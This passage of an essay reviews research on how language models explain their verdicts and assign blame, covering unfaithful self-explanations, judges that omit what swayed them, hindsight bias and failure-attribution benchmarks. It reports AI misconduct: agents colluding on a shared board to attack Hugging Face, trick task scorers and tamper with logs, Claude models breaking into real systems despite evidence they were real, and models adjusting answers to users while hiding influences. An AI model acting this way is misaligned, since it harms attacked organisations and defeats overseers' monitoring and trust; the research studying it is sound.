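If the predictions were right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. The 18 models' actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped slightly more (by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points) than explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

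The gain varied a lot by subject, however, averaging 43 percent for predicting diabetes but only 6 percent for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, which are the closest of the seven subjects to blame. In one dilemma, four men would die if the car continued and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. About 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors.

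Models also seem to be poor at simulating themselves. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in a counterfactual situation. Its remedy is to let the model ask a fresh copy of itself the altered question and see the answer. This is a kind of replay of the model's own judgment, instead of the actions of the agent it is judging.

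*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit a text just enough to change their own answer about it. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When asked to identify the key evidence first, the models made edits that were closer to what people had marked as important, but those edits changed the models' answers less often. So asking a model judging blame to state what mattered could make its reasons look more human while making them less accurate.

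### Training models to give reasons that predict

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to fix the problem by training. They rewarded a model for written reasoning that allowed another model to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In most of their experiments, they changed the question by removing a hint, such as the user's opinion.

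In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong for someone to eat her husband's last donut and added that the answer was probably no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion, called the act minor and answered no. Training made its reasoning more honest. Afterward, the model wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable but that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and it again answered no.

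On a set of logic problems, the share of influential hints that a monitor could detect from the reasoning rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. But with more varied changes to the question, prediction improved by only about 2 percentage points, and some of that gain came from more consistent answers instead of better reasoning. Training on hints didn't help with these other changes, and training on the other changes didn't help with hints.

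The method also worked poorly for hints that an answer was wrong. For Qwen3-235B, a score that combines missed hints and false alarms improved only from 53 to 57 percent for these hints, compared with 34 to 72 percent for hints that favoured an answer. This might matter for blame, since an excuse is a reason against a verdict. Even a model that had learned to admit to following hints could write a counterfactual about a retriever without using it to reach its verdict.

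### Judges that leave out what moved them

The hints in these experiments were fairly blatant. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) used subtler ones in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They asked six models to choose the better of two answers or stories and give a reason, and attached irrelevant labels to the texts, such as "written in 1950" and "written in 2025". They then measured how much swapping the labels changed the share of verdicts in favour of the first text.

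With short stories, swapping the dates changed Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, and none of its explanations mentioned the dates. GPT-4o's choices changed by 16 points for stories and 30 for factual answers, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either. Qwen3-235B's choices changed by 32 points for factual answers, and 57 percent of its explanations mentioned the dates. For stories, its choices changed almost as much, but only 5 percent of its explanations mentioned them.

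Explanations can also mention things that made little difference. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, Qwen3-235B mentioned the labels in 46 percent of its explanations of factual verdicts, although swapping them changed its choices by only 3 points. So we can't tell whether a counterfactual affected a verdict from whether the explanation includes a phrase like "had it done X". These judges are older models, and newer ones may be less affected by labels.

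Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models compare two summaries of a document. The models first saw each summary falsely labeled as the work of a language model or of older software, and then saw the true labels. They changed their verdict in 75 to 85 percent of cases, but in only 5 to 22 percent when they had to write down their evidence before choosing and couldn't revise that evidence.

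This looks like a promising way to make a judge commit to its counterfactuals before it assigns blame. But most of the tests used two summaries with the same content, and judges that had to commit to their evidence usually called such pairs a tie when they saw no labels. These judges may have changed their verdicts less because they had no preference to reverse. Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. These figures are hard to believe, because even unrelated texts would score about 0.5 by their formula.

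If a model's explanations omit important influences, researchers have to look for them inside the model. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) keep a model's response fixed and measure how a suggestion in the prompt changes the probability of each next piece of text. They then train a module to produce the same change by editing the model's internal activity. This helps locate where in the model the suggestion has its effect, even if the response never mentions it.

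### Finding the failing step inside a model

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, studied a task closer to blame. A model reads the transcript of an agent's failed run and has to name the earliest step whose error caused the failure. The transcripts come from the Who&When benchmark, where annotators have marked that step. The researchers passed each transcript through seven small open models and recorded the models' internal activity at the end of every step. They trained a probe on this activity from some of the transcripts to score each step, and took the highest-scoring step in a new transcript as the probe's answer.

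The table shows how often each method found the marked step, as a percentage, for three of the models. The prompting column gives the best result from three ways of simply asking the model. The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Runs | Prompting | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Short | 23.8 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| | Long | 10.7 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Short | 14.3 | 47.6 | 30.2 |
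| | Long | 7.1 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Short | 11.1 | 44.4 | 22.2 |
| | Long | 7.1 | 21.4 | 17.9 |

The probe did better than prompting for all seven models. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the failing step but don't express it, and call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

The gap could also arise because the probe learned from examples of what annotators mark, while the prompted models got none. The probe may have learned that marked steps tend to come at a certain point in a run or include certain agents or phrases. The study reports no comparison with a classifier that sees only a step's position or wording, so we can't tell how much of the gap such patterns explain. The samples are also small. The scores are all multiples of 1/63 for short runs and 1/28 for long ones, which suggests that the test sets had only 63 short runs and 28 long ones.

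Even if the probe detects errors, it probably isn't detecting a simulation of what would have happened without them. These models process text from left to right, so the activity at the end of a step can't depend on anything later in the transcript. In the refund run, the activity at the end of the retriever's step would be identical whether the checker later caught the mistake or let it through. But whether the retriever's error caused the shop to overpay depends on what the checker did. At most, the probe can detect that a step looks like the kind of error that makes a run fail.

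*Grafting* is an attempt to make the models' answers reflect information that the probe suggests the models already have. It uses attention heads, the components that determine which earlier parts of a text a model draws on. Zheng and colleagues first find up to five heads that focus most often on the marked step in the training transcripts. In a new transcript, they take the step that most of these heads focus on. They then push the model's answer towards that step's number by adjusting the heads that most influence the answer.

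For Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised accuracy from 14 to 30 percent on short runs but only from 7 to 11 percent on long ones. Unlike the probe, these heads can draw on the whole transcript. But the researchers chose them using marked transcripts, so they too may follow position or wording. Grafting shows that an intervention can change the answer, but not that the information normally causes the answer. If anything, the improvement from grafting suggests that the information normally has little influence.

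There is also no sign yet of the same gap in leading models. With prompting alone, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra identified the marked step in 52 percent of the short runs and Claude Opus 4.8 identified it in 39 percent of the long ones. Both scores are higher than any probe's on the small models.

*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about successful probes. The study supplied Qwen2.5-7B with records of experiments on a system and trained probes to recover how the system worked from the model's activity, which contained substantial information about it. But when the delay between causes and effects changed, a simple probe scored 0.583, where 0.5 is guessing, and a more flexible one scored 0.250. If the model's activity had really represented how the system worked, the probes should have done better in the new cases.

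### Do language models have a world to simulate?

To simulate a second search, a model must represent what searches do and what the other agents would do with the results. Cognitive scientists call such a representation a structured world model. It should work the same way whatever objects are involved, so someone who understands "north of" should be able to apply it to a city or a painting. The alternative is pattern matching, in which the whole description, including irrelevant details, cues the answer.

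Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, review the evidence on whether language models have world models. Researchers have found that language models encode the state of a board game, the structure of colour and space, and abstract relations between symbols. But language models also often solve one version of a problem and fail another with the same structure, which is evidence against a world model but doesn't prove that one is missing.

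Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday problems. In one, soup is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People were right only 71 percent of the time overall, and the language models tended to make the same mistakes. Small changes to a problem greatly affected people's answers. With coffee on the table, 79 percent of people correctly said it would get colder, but with stew, fewer than 1 percent did.

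To see what produced the human-like answers, the researchers identified attention heads that responded mainly to changes in the relation, such as "north of" to "south of", and others that responded mainly to changes in content, such as a painting to a mountain. When they switched off the content-sensitive heads in Gemma 4 12B, the answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

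This is evidence that pattern matching makes these models human-like, but the result is partly built into the measure. People's accuracy varied with content, so the heads that respond to content were likely to matter most for reproducing that variation. Someone with a good mental model of a kitchen might also treat stew and coffee differently, because people heat stew on a stove and a writer would be unlikely to mention the stove otherwise. That explanation works less well for another result, in which people were twice as likely to think an empty teapot had made a table wet as to think an empty jar had.

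Studdiford and Lupyan say that their results don't rule out world models in either language models or people. The two best performers, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, got 90 and 87 percent right and resembled people less because they avoided people's mistakes. The researchers couldn't examine how these two models reached their answers.

The best evidence that people simulate what would have happened comes from studies using animations, where they can watch a ball and follow its likely path. People who read a story about blame may rely much more on familiar patterns. If so, a language model could assign blame as people do without either of them simulating anything.

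### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to have looked for an imagined alternative inside a language model while it assigns blame. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) studies how the ability to reason about counterfactuals emerges from examples in a prompt, but not in judgments of blame. The closest study of moral judgment inside models is *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), which covers 14 models. It found attention heads that were necessary for moral judgments in most of the models, but they were at least as important for other normative judgments. The heads seem to process how a sentence expresses an evaluation, not its moral content.

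A decisive experiment could start with many pairs of transcripts like the two versions of the refund run. The current policy would be on file in only one transcript of each pair, while the agents' behavior and the shop's loss would be the same in both. The researchers would check that the model blames the retriever less when the policy is missing. They would then train a probe to predict whether another search would have worked, and test it in unrelated settings, such as a hospital or a warehouse.

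Next, they would copy the activity that the probe had identified from the version without the policy into the version with it, leaving the text unchanged. If the model rates the retriever's blame at 8 out of 10 when the policy is on file and 3 when it is missing, and the copied activity lowers the rating from 8 to 4, the state accounts for

(8 − 4) / (8 − 3) = 0.8

or 80 percent of the difference. The model should still describe what actually happened in the same way. Copying other activity of similar size, such as activity related to the retriever's duties, should have much less effect.

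That would show that a representation of the alternative outcome causes the verdict, but not that the model worked out that outcome by simulating the events. To test that, the researchers could add a third version, in which the policy is on file but the payer refunds the full price whatever the policy says. Another search would have found the right document but would not have changed the refund. A model that had only learned to excuse searchers when documents are missing would blame the retriever as much as before, while one that simulates should blame it less. If the model simulates, its activity should also represent the intermediate step, the sum the payer would have entered, and altering that representation should change the verdict.

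A negative result would be harder to interpret. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that neural networks are highly redundant, so removing one internal cause may change nothing because another has the same effect. This is the same problem as in the case of the two merged fires. To rule out redundancy, the researchers would have to alter several parts of the network together.

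Only people with access to a model's internal activity can run such an experiment. For the leading closed models, that mostly means their developers. Asking a model about its own workings can't replace the experiment. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models without special training mostly guessed at random when asked to predict whether altering a piece of internal activity would change an answer.

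## Foreseeability, hindsight and fault in incident reports

The author of an incident report already knows how things ended. To an investigator who opens the refund transcript after the shop has noticed the missing 100 dollars, the date on the old policy looks like an obvious warning. The payer knew nothing of any loss when it read the policy, and saw the date as one line in an official-looking document.

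Whether another act would have prevented a harm and whether the agent could have foreseen the harm are separate questions. A driver whose car is hit by a falling tree would have been safe if they had left home ten minutes later, but they had no reason to wait. We can use everything we now know to judge whether another act would have prevented the harm. Foreseeability is the probability of the harm given only what the agent knew, or should have found out, at the time. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate that probability after learning that the harm occurred.

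*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of bias in news writing, lists typical signs of bias, such as the phrase "they should have known" and early warnings quoted without the uncertainty of the time. A writer can still conclude that the critics were right, as long as they acknowledge that opinion was divided. Scoring decisions by their results causes a similar problem, because a sound decision can score badly due to something outside the decision maker's control (*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, 2026).

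### How a flood changes what a farmer should have known

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, by Kneer and Skoczeń, reports ten experiments with 2,043 people in total. In the first, 169 people read about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers live near a river that flooded two years ago. She has taken precautions in previous years, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children.

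Each person read one version and answered six questions. Two were about probability: how likely a flood had objectively been, and whether Ms Russel had good reasons to believe there would be none. Two were about her state of mind: whether she was aware of a substantial risk (recklessness) and whether she should have been (negligence). The last two were about blame and punishment. People who read about the flood judged her more harshly on all six. The difference was 0.70 standard deviations for blame and 1.18 for punishment.

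Kneer and Skoczeń then analysed how the ratings were related. The flood made people think that Ms Russel had less reason to feel safe, which made her seem more negligent and therefore more to blame. Once the researchers accounted for these two ratings, the outcome had no significant further effect on blame. But about two-thirds of its effect on punishment was direct. This analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, since the same people gave all the ratings in a fixed order and may have tried to keep their answers consistent.

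In the second experiment, 84 people saw both versions side by side, with a different farmer in each. The effect on blame fell to 0.49 and the effect on punishment to 0.63. About 80 percent of people gave the two farmers the same ratings for negligence, and a similar proportion put the probabilities within five points of each other. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that most people don't think the outcome should affect these judgments, so when it does, they are making a mistake by their own standards. Only about half gave the farmers the same punishment, so many people seem to think punishment should depend on the outcome.

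The researchers tried three remedies:

- **Estimating first.** In the third experiment, 175 people estimated the probabilities before they learned the ending. The effects were somewhat smaller than in the first experiment, but the improvement was not statistically significant.
- **Imagining other endings.** Other participants considered how else things might have turned out. This helped somewhat, but didn't remove the effect.
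- **Hearing from an expert.** An expert told participants how likely the harm had been beforehand. This worked best.

The second remedy matters here because it involves imagining a counterfactual. Someone can imagine that the river stayed low and still overestimate how clearly Ms Russel should have seen the flood coming.

Experts also seem to judge a decision more harshly when it turns out badly. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored the diagnostic decisions in six case reports. Each report had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave the outcome. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. A score of 5 or less meant insufficient.

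*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a repeat of a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey on a doctor's decision to operate. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision at 1.66 if the operation succeeded and 0.88 if the patient died. The story gave the risk of death in advance, as 8 percent in one version and 2 percent in the other, and the risk was apparently lower in the version where the patient died. So stating the probability doesn't always stop the outcome from affecting people's judgments, at least when they are asked whether a decision was correct.

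### What a reader can fairly learn from the outcome

Some updating on outcomes is rational. Suppose a reader thinks the yearly risk of a flood is equally likely to be 1 or 10 percent, which gives an average of 5.5 percent. If the reader then learns of a flood, they should use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the higher figure from 0.5 to 0.91, which raises the estimated risk to 9.2 percent.

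Kneer and Skoczeń discuss a reply of this kind, which they call the Rationality View, and answer it with the side-by-side experiment. That answer isn't decisive, because a reader who sees two identical farms, one flooded and one dry, can reasonably infer that both faced the same risk, whereas a reader who sees only the flood has different evidence. The success of the expert's estimate also fits the Rationality View, since a reader who already knows the risk learns nothing more about it from the outcome.

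But this defence covers only the actual risk. The outcome affected blame through judgments about what Ms Russel had reason to believe before the flood, and the flood is weak evidence of that, particularly if nobody saw it coming.

Outcomes can also be evidence of how someone behaved. If half of all drivers are careless, and careless drivers crash five times as often as careful ones, then five in six drivers who crash are careless. *They Should Have Known Better* reports that when a story about an accident doesn't mention how careful the agent was, people often infer negligence and judge the agent accordingly. It argues that researchers have therefore often overestimated the effect of the outcome itself. Nautilus likewise suggests that people judge by outcomes because someone often is responsible when the outcome is bad.

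This reply works best for short stories that leave out details. The complete transcript of an agent's run shows whether the checker compared the refund with the policy, so a reader doesn't need to infer this from the shop's loss.

### Language models that know the ending

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave Kneer and Skoczeń's flood story to GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The models estimated the probabilities, were then told the ending, and answered the six questions. Gemini Pro gave only 28 usable answers out of 100, and the ending reliably changed only its probability ratings. For the other three models, the ending changed all six ratings, by between 1.43 and 5.97 standard deviations. The largest effect among people was 0.83 standard deviations.

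These figures exaggerate the difference between models and people because the models' answers varied less. The average standard deviation was 0.88 for models and 1.62 for people. If people's answers had varied as little as the models' did, the same raw difference in their answers would give an effect of about 1.5 instead of 0.83. This lower variation could account for the smallest of the models' effects, but not the largest.

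The models no longer behaved alike when they saw both endings together. GPT-4 put the objective probability of a flood at 50 percent for both farmers in all 99 of its usable answers and didn't rate either as significantly more negligent, but it still gave more blame and punishment to the one whose workers died. Most of Llama 2's outcome effects grew. For Claude 2.1, the effect on negligence shrank but remained large, while the effect on blame grew. Showing both endings side by side therefore doesn't reliably reduce outcome effects in models, even though it helps people.

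All four models are now about three years old. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models from 2025 on a different kind of outcome effect. A student lends a classmate her iPad, and the classmate either returns it or breaks it. The student does the same thing in both versions, but the models rated the student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the iPad broke. The benchmark for people, from an earlier study, was 0.5. Each model answered only ten times per version, and the ratings concern the victim's character, not anyone's negligence.

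How far newer models show hindsight bias when they judge negligence remains unclear. Two other recent studies come close to the question, but neither varied the outcome. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) collected 5,544 judgments from seven models about negligence in accident stories, to test whether the cost of a precaution matters more than how common it is. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) varied the order of the evidence in six real criminal cases, and whether the model rated the defendant's guilt partway through as well as at the end. Both changes affected GPT-4o's final ratings and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5.2's, and instructions to deliberate carefully didn't reliably help.

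Incident reports often include a judgment about fault as well as the outcome. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that an earlier score left in the prompt influenced the models acting as judges. Where the researchers tried warning the models about the score, the warning didn't reduce the effect. A report that begins with "root cause: operator error" may similarly influence a model's own judgment about fault.

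*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) measured the gap between recognising evidence and finding it by having ten language models diagnose patients. The models were right 33.1 percent of the time when they had to request three pieces of evidence without knowing what each would show, compared with 73.5 percent when they worked from evidence selected with the results already known. With twelve requests, they still reached only 52.5 percent, compared with 77.3 percent in hindsight. A report that presents only the three decisive findings can therefore make a missed diagnosis look much more careless than it was.

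People can't forget an ending once they know it, but an investigator could give a fresh copy of a model the transcript up to the disputed step, withhold the rest, and ask how likely various harms are. For well-known incidents, though, the model may have learned the ending in training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gave a model only a company and a date and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly its answers indicated knowledge of what the share price did next. The average was about 0.88 for 2020, which was in the training period, and never above 0.0001 for dates in 2024, after training ended. Withholding the ending is therefore safest for incidents that happened after the model's training.

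### Models reading accounts of real events

A model's verdict can also depend on how an account is told. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models assigned fault in 2,939 personal accounts of real conflicts. Retelling the accounts in the third person changed 27.3 percent of the verdicts. The models became less likely to blame one side and more likely to say that everyone or no one was at fault. Incident reports are usually written in the third person, so turning a participant's statement into a report could by itself change whom a model blames.

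Narrators also drew more blame when they criticized themselves, and attempts to justify themselves tended to have the same effect. An engineer who lists their own mistakes after an outage might therefore be blamed more than one who describes the same events neutrally.

Who was involved can also bias a model's judgment of blame. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, like people, tend to blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same harm.

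These studies show what can change a model's verdict, but they don't compare verdicts with the findings of accident investigators, so they don't measure how often models identify the right cause in an aviation, medical or traffic report. Measuring this would require reports with the official conclusions removed and, ideally, cases where investigators had tested the cause by reconstruction.

Investigators already rely on models for this kind of reading. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, drew on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The three investigators had to leave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". One of their tools was especially poor at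 telling whether the agents under investigation aimed to trick the program that scored their tasks or to tamper with the logs. The investigators also at first mistook a word in the messages for the name of a project phase. It usually referred to the agent coordinating much of the work, so misreading it could hide that agent's role.

### How people divide causality among an AI, its user and its developer

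Incidents involving AI also raise the question of how much people attribute to the AI. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people about an AI that makes money by hacking bank accounts. In one version, the user orders the hacking. In another, the user asks only for money and the AI chooses the method. In the third, the AI chooses both the goal and the method. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, first for the AI and then for the user.

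| What the AI chose | Causality | Blame | Foreseeability | Likelihood of the harm without this party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor method | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 | No significant difference |
| The method | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 | 19 / 41 |
| The goal and the method | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 69 / 41 | 29 / 48 |

In the last two versions, people's counterfactual judgments matched their causal ones. They thought the AI was more of a cause, and that the harm would have been less likely without it. When the user ordered the hacking, people thought removing either party would make about the same difference, but they rated the user 20 points higher for causality and 39 points higher for blame. Counterfactuals about removing a party can't explain those gaps. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people hold whichever party acted knowingly and without outside constraint more responsible.

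Letting the AI choose its own goal hardly changed the ratings, so autonomy doesn't fully explain them either. With the roles swapped, people judged the human more of a cause than the AI, even when both did the same thing. Adding the developer to the story lowered the user's causality rating but not the AI's. When the story split the AI into a language model and a component that acts, people attributed more of the harm to the acting component.

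Every version ended in harm, so people judged foreseeability in hindsight. However, outcomes may affect judgments of an AI differently from judgments of people. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people blamed an artificial agent less, and thought it had known less, when it caused harm than when it took the same risk and caused none. They call this the inverse outcome effect and suspect it arises because people want to avoid leaving nobody responsible. A model that had learned to judge as people do might therefore blame another AI less when it causes harm, which is when an investigator most needs an explanation.

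### A misconfiguration and disregarded evidence

In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, so the misconfiguration passes the but-for test. The models also disregarded evidence that their targets were real. This seems to pass the test too, because a model that noticed the evidence and stopped would have done no harm. Both causes were necessary, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

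Whether the harm would have happened without the model's disregard for the possibility that its target was real depends on what we imagine in place of that disregard. Anthropic replayed one incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, from a point just before the model committed to the harmful plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. But the model still acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of replays, roughly as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real reliably stopped it from following its original plan. If the model had doubted instead of disregarding the possibility, it would therefore probably still have caused the harm, and its willingness to carry on despite doubt made more of a difference.

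To assess what the model could have known, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident by itself. The copies judged that 79 percent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised evidence as real in about 1 percent of its actions. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts could use an AI system's own predictive abilities to establish what was foreseeable, much as they use a manufacturer's internal risk assessments. The copies' answers would be evidence of that kind.

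However, 79 percent probably overstates what the model should have realised. The copies were asked directly whether the evidence was real, and they saw it without the context in which the model had been told that it had no internet access. The investigators also knew the answer when they chose the question. Anthropic's stronger argument for calling the model negligent is that the model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, although its plan required steps unlikely to be part of an exercise.

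The model's apparent awareness also changed during the run. Anthropic paused the transcript at different points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of replays when asked shortly after it had settled on the plan, but in almost none when asked as it carried the plan out. A judge who looked only at the harmful step would conclude that the model had not foreseen any effect on real systems.

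Anthropic also changed its assessment. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. The company now says it relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs. Some of its automated monitors would have made the same mistake, because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The outcome was already known in July, so the change came from new evidence rather than hindsight.

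### Seven hundred agents and one attack

In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. If we assume, for simplicity, that any one of the 700 would have been enough to carry out the attack, then it would have depended on a given agent only if the other 699 had stayed out. Each agent's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/(699 + 1), or 1/700.

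METR's findings count against the idealisation, because agents in the joint projects that led to the attack reached milestones that none could have reached alone. If the attack had needed at least k of the 700 agents, 700 − k others would have had to drop out before any one agent became decisive, and each agent's responsibility would be 1/(701 − k). That is 1/101 if k is 600, and 1, or full responsibility, if k is 700. Nobody knows the true value of k, but the lowest figure this simple model allows is 1/700, when k is 1.

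The formula also treats the agents as interchangeable, but one of them coordinated much of the work. While it was active, it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received assignments that could be traced to it. Removing that agent would probably have changed more than removing one that arrived late and followed instructions.

Imagining one agent refusing while the other 699 carry on is also artificial, because many of them were copies of the same few models. A change in training that made one copy refuse would probably have made many others refuse too. Proper isolation would have ended the agents' cooperation, and many had started looking for ways to cheat only because their tasks were unintentionally impossible. Isolation and task design were matters for the people who built and ran the tests. If one such change would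 have prevented the attack, the formula gives the failure to make it a responsibility of 1, however small each agent's figure is.

Blame depends on what the agents knew and intended, so 1/700 doesn't measure it either. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent decided that the attack was malicious and refused to take part. Its refusal didn't stop the attack, but it shows that the others could have refused too.

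## The decisive error in an agent's run

One agent's refusal changes little when 700 agents join an attack, but most failed runs involve far fewer agents, and a developer fixing one usually wants to know which step went wrong. In failure attribution, a judge reads the transcript of a failed run and names the agent and the step responsible. Benchmarks compare the judge's answer with a single "decisive step", but they define that step differently. In the refund example, the definition determines which agent is the right answer.

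### Earliest rescue and point of no return

Many studies use the definition from the Who&When benchmark of 2025. A step is decisive if correcting it, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts:

i* = min { i : correcting step i turns the failure into a success }

We can call this step the earliest rescue. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the point of no return, which is the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails:

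t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

In the refund run, correcting any of the three errors would have prevented the loss, so the earliest rescue is the first error, the retriever's search. The run could still have succeeded after the payer entered the wrong sum, but not after the checker approved the refund, so the approval is the point of no return. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later. They hold the verifier responsible because its job was to catch such errors.

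When several errors are each necessary for a failure, the earliest rescue is the first error and the point of no return is the last. The two definitions also differ when either of two errors would have been enough to cause the failure. Suppose an agent wrongly cancels two non-refundable tickets. Correcting one cancellation leaves the other, so no single correction rescues the run, which is the same problem as with the two fires. The point of no return is still the first cancellation, because the run was already lost after it.

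Omissions are harder to locate under both definitions. The checker's omission is easy to locate because the checker approved the refund at a particular step. But suppose an agent has to pay a refund and email a receipt, and it stops after paying. It could have sent the receipt at almost any step, so the earliest step where a different action would have rescued the run may be the first, which nobody would call a mistake. The run also has no point of no return before it ends, because until then the agent could still send the receipt.

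| Failure | Earliest rescue | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| Three errors, all necessary (the refund run) | Retriever's search | Checker's approval |
| Two irreversible errors, either one enough | None | The first of the two |
| The agent stops before finishing the task | The first step at which the missing act would have worked | None until the run ends |

Small differences in wording matter too. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, assume that the rest of the run unfolds correctly after the correction. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, let it unfold "accordingly", which presumably means that the agents can still make their later mistakes. Suppose the retriever first opened the wrong folder, noticed, and then fetched the outdated policy. If everything goes right after a correction, opening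 the right folder would count as the earliest rescue, although the slip did no harm. If the agents act as they otherwise would, the retriever still fetches the outdated policy, so the slip doesn't count. Qi and colleagues' annotators probably don't apply the *TRAJDEBUG* wording literally, since they were asked to set aside mistakes that the agent later repaired.

"Feasible" is also vague. A language model can in principle write almost anything, so a lucky recovery remains possible until very late in most runs. If no agent could have prevented the failure, every continuation fails from the start, so the formula for the point of no return gives the first step, even though that step made no difference. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses a third wording, the earliest step that introduces the error responsible for the failure, which leaves open which error was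 responsible.

### Judges that only read

Who&When contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts discussed the failures to agree on the decisive steps. In 2025, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best for identifying the decisive step was right 14.2 percent of the time. The second figure is out of date, though people still cite it as evidence that language models can't find the decisive step.

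*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on its 126 shorter runs. GPT-5.5 scored highest, naming the marked step in 45 percent of them, compared with 12 percent for random guessing, but there were too few runs to separate it from the next three models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, tested separately, scored between 45 and 50 percent over repeated attempts. When the models could name three steps, the leading four included the marked one in 67 to 75 percent of the runs.

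The prompt also affects the result. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 named the marked step in 41 percent of these 126 runs, while Qi and colleagues, who used a different prompt, found that it did so in only 29 percent. A gap of a few points between two models in different studies is therefore very weak evidence that one is better at this task.

Judges do much worse on long runs. Qi and colleagues gave seven models the transcripts of failed coding runs that averaged 120 steps, and the best models found the marked step in 17 percent of them. One reason is that long runs contain many mistakes. Annotators found 381 errors in a sample of 50 failed runs, or between seven and eight per run, of which only one was the marked error. The agents later repaired 62 percent of the others, so a judge that blames the first mistake it sees will often blame a harmless one.

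Besides the marked errors, another 104 of these errors lasted until the end of their runs, or about two per run. If some of them were serious enough to make a run fail on their own, correcting the marked error would not have made that run succeed. The annotators could not check this by reading.

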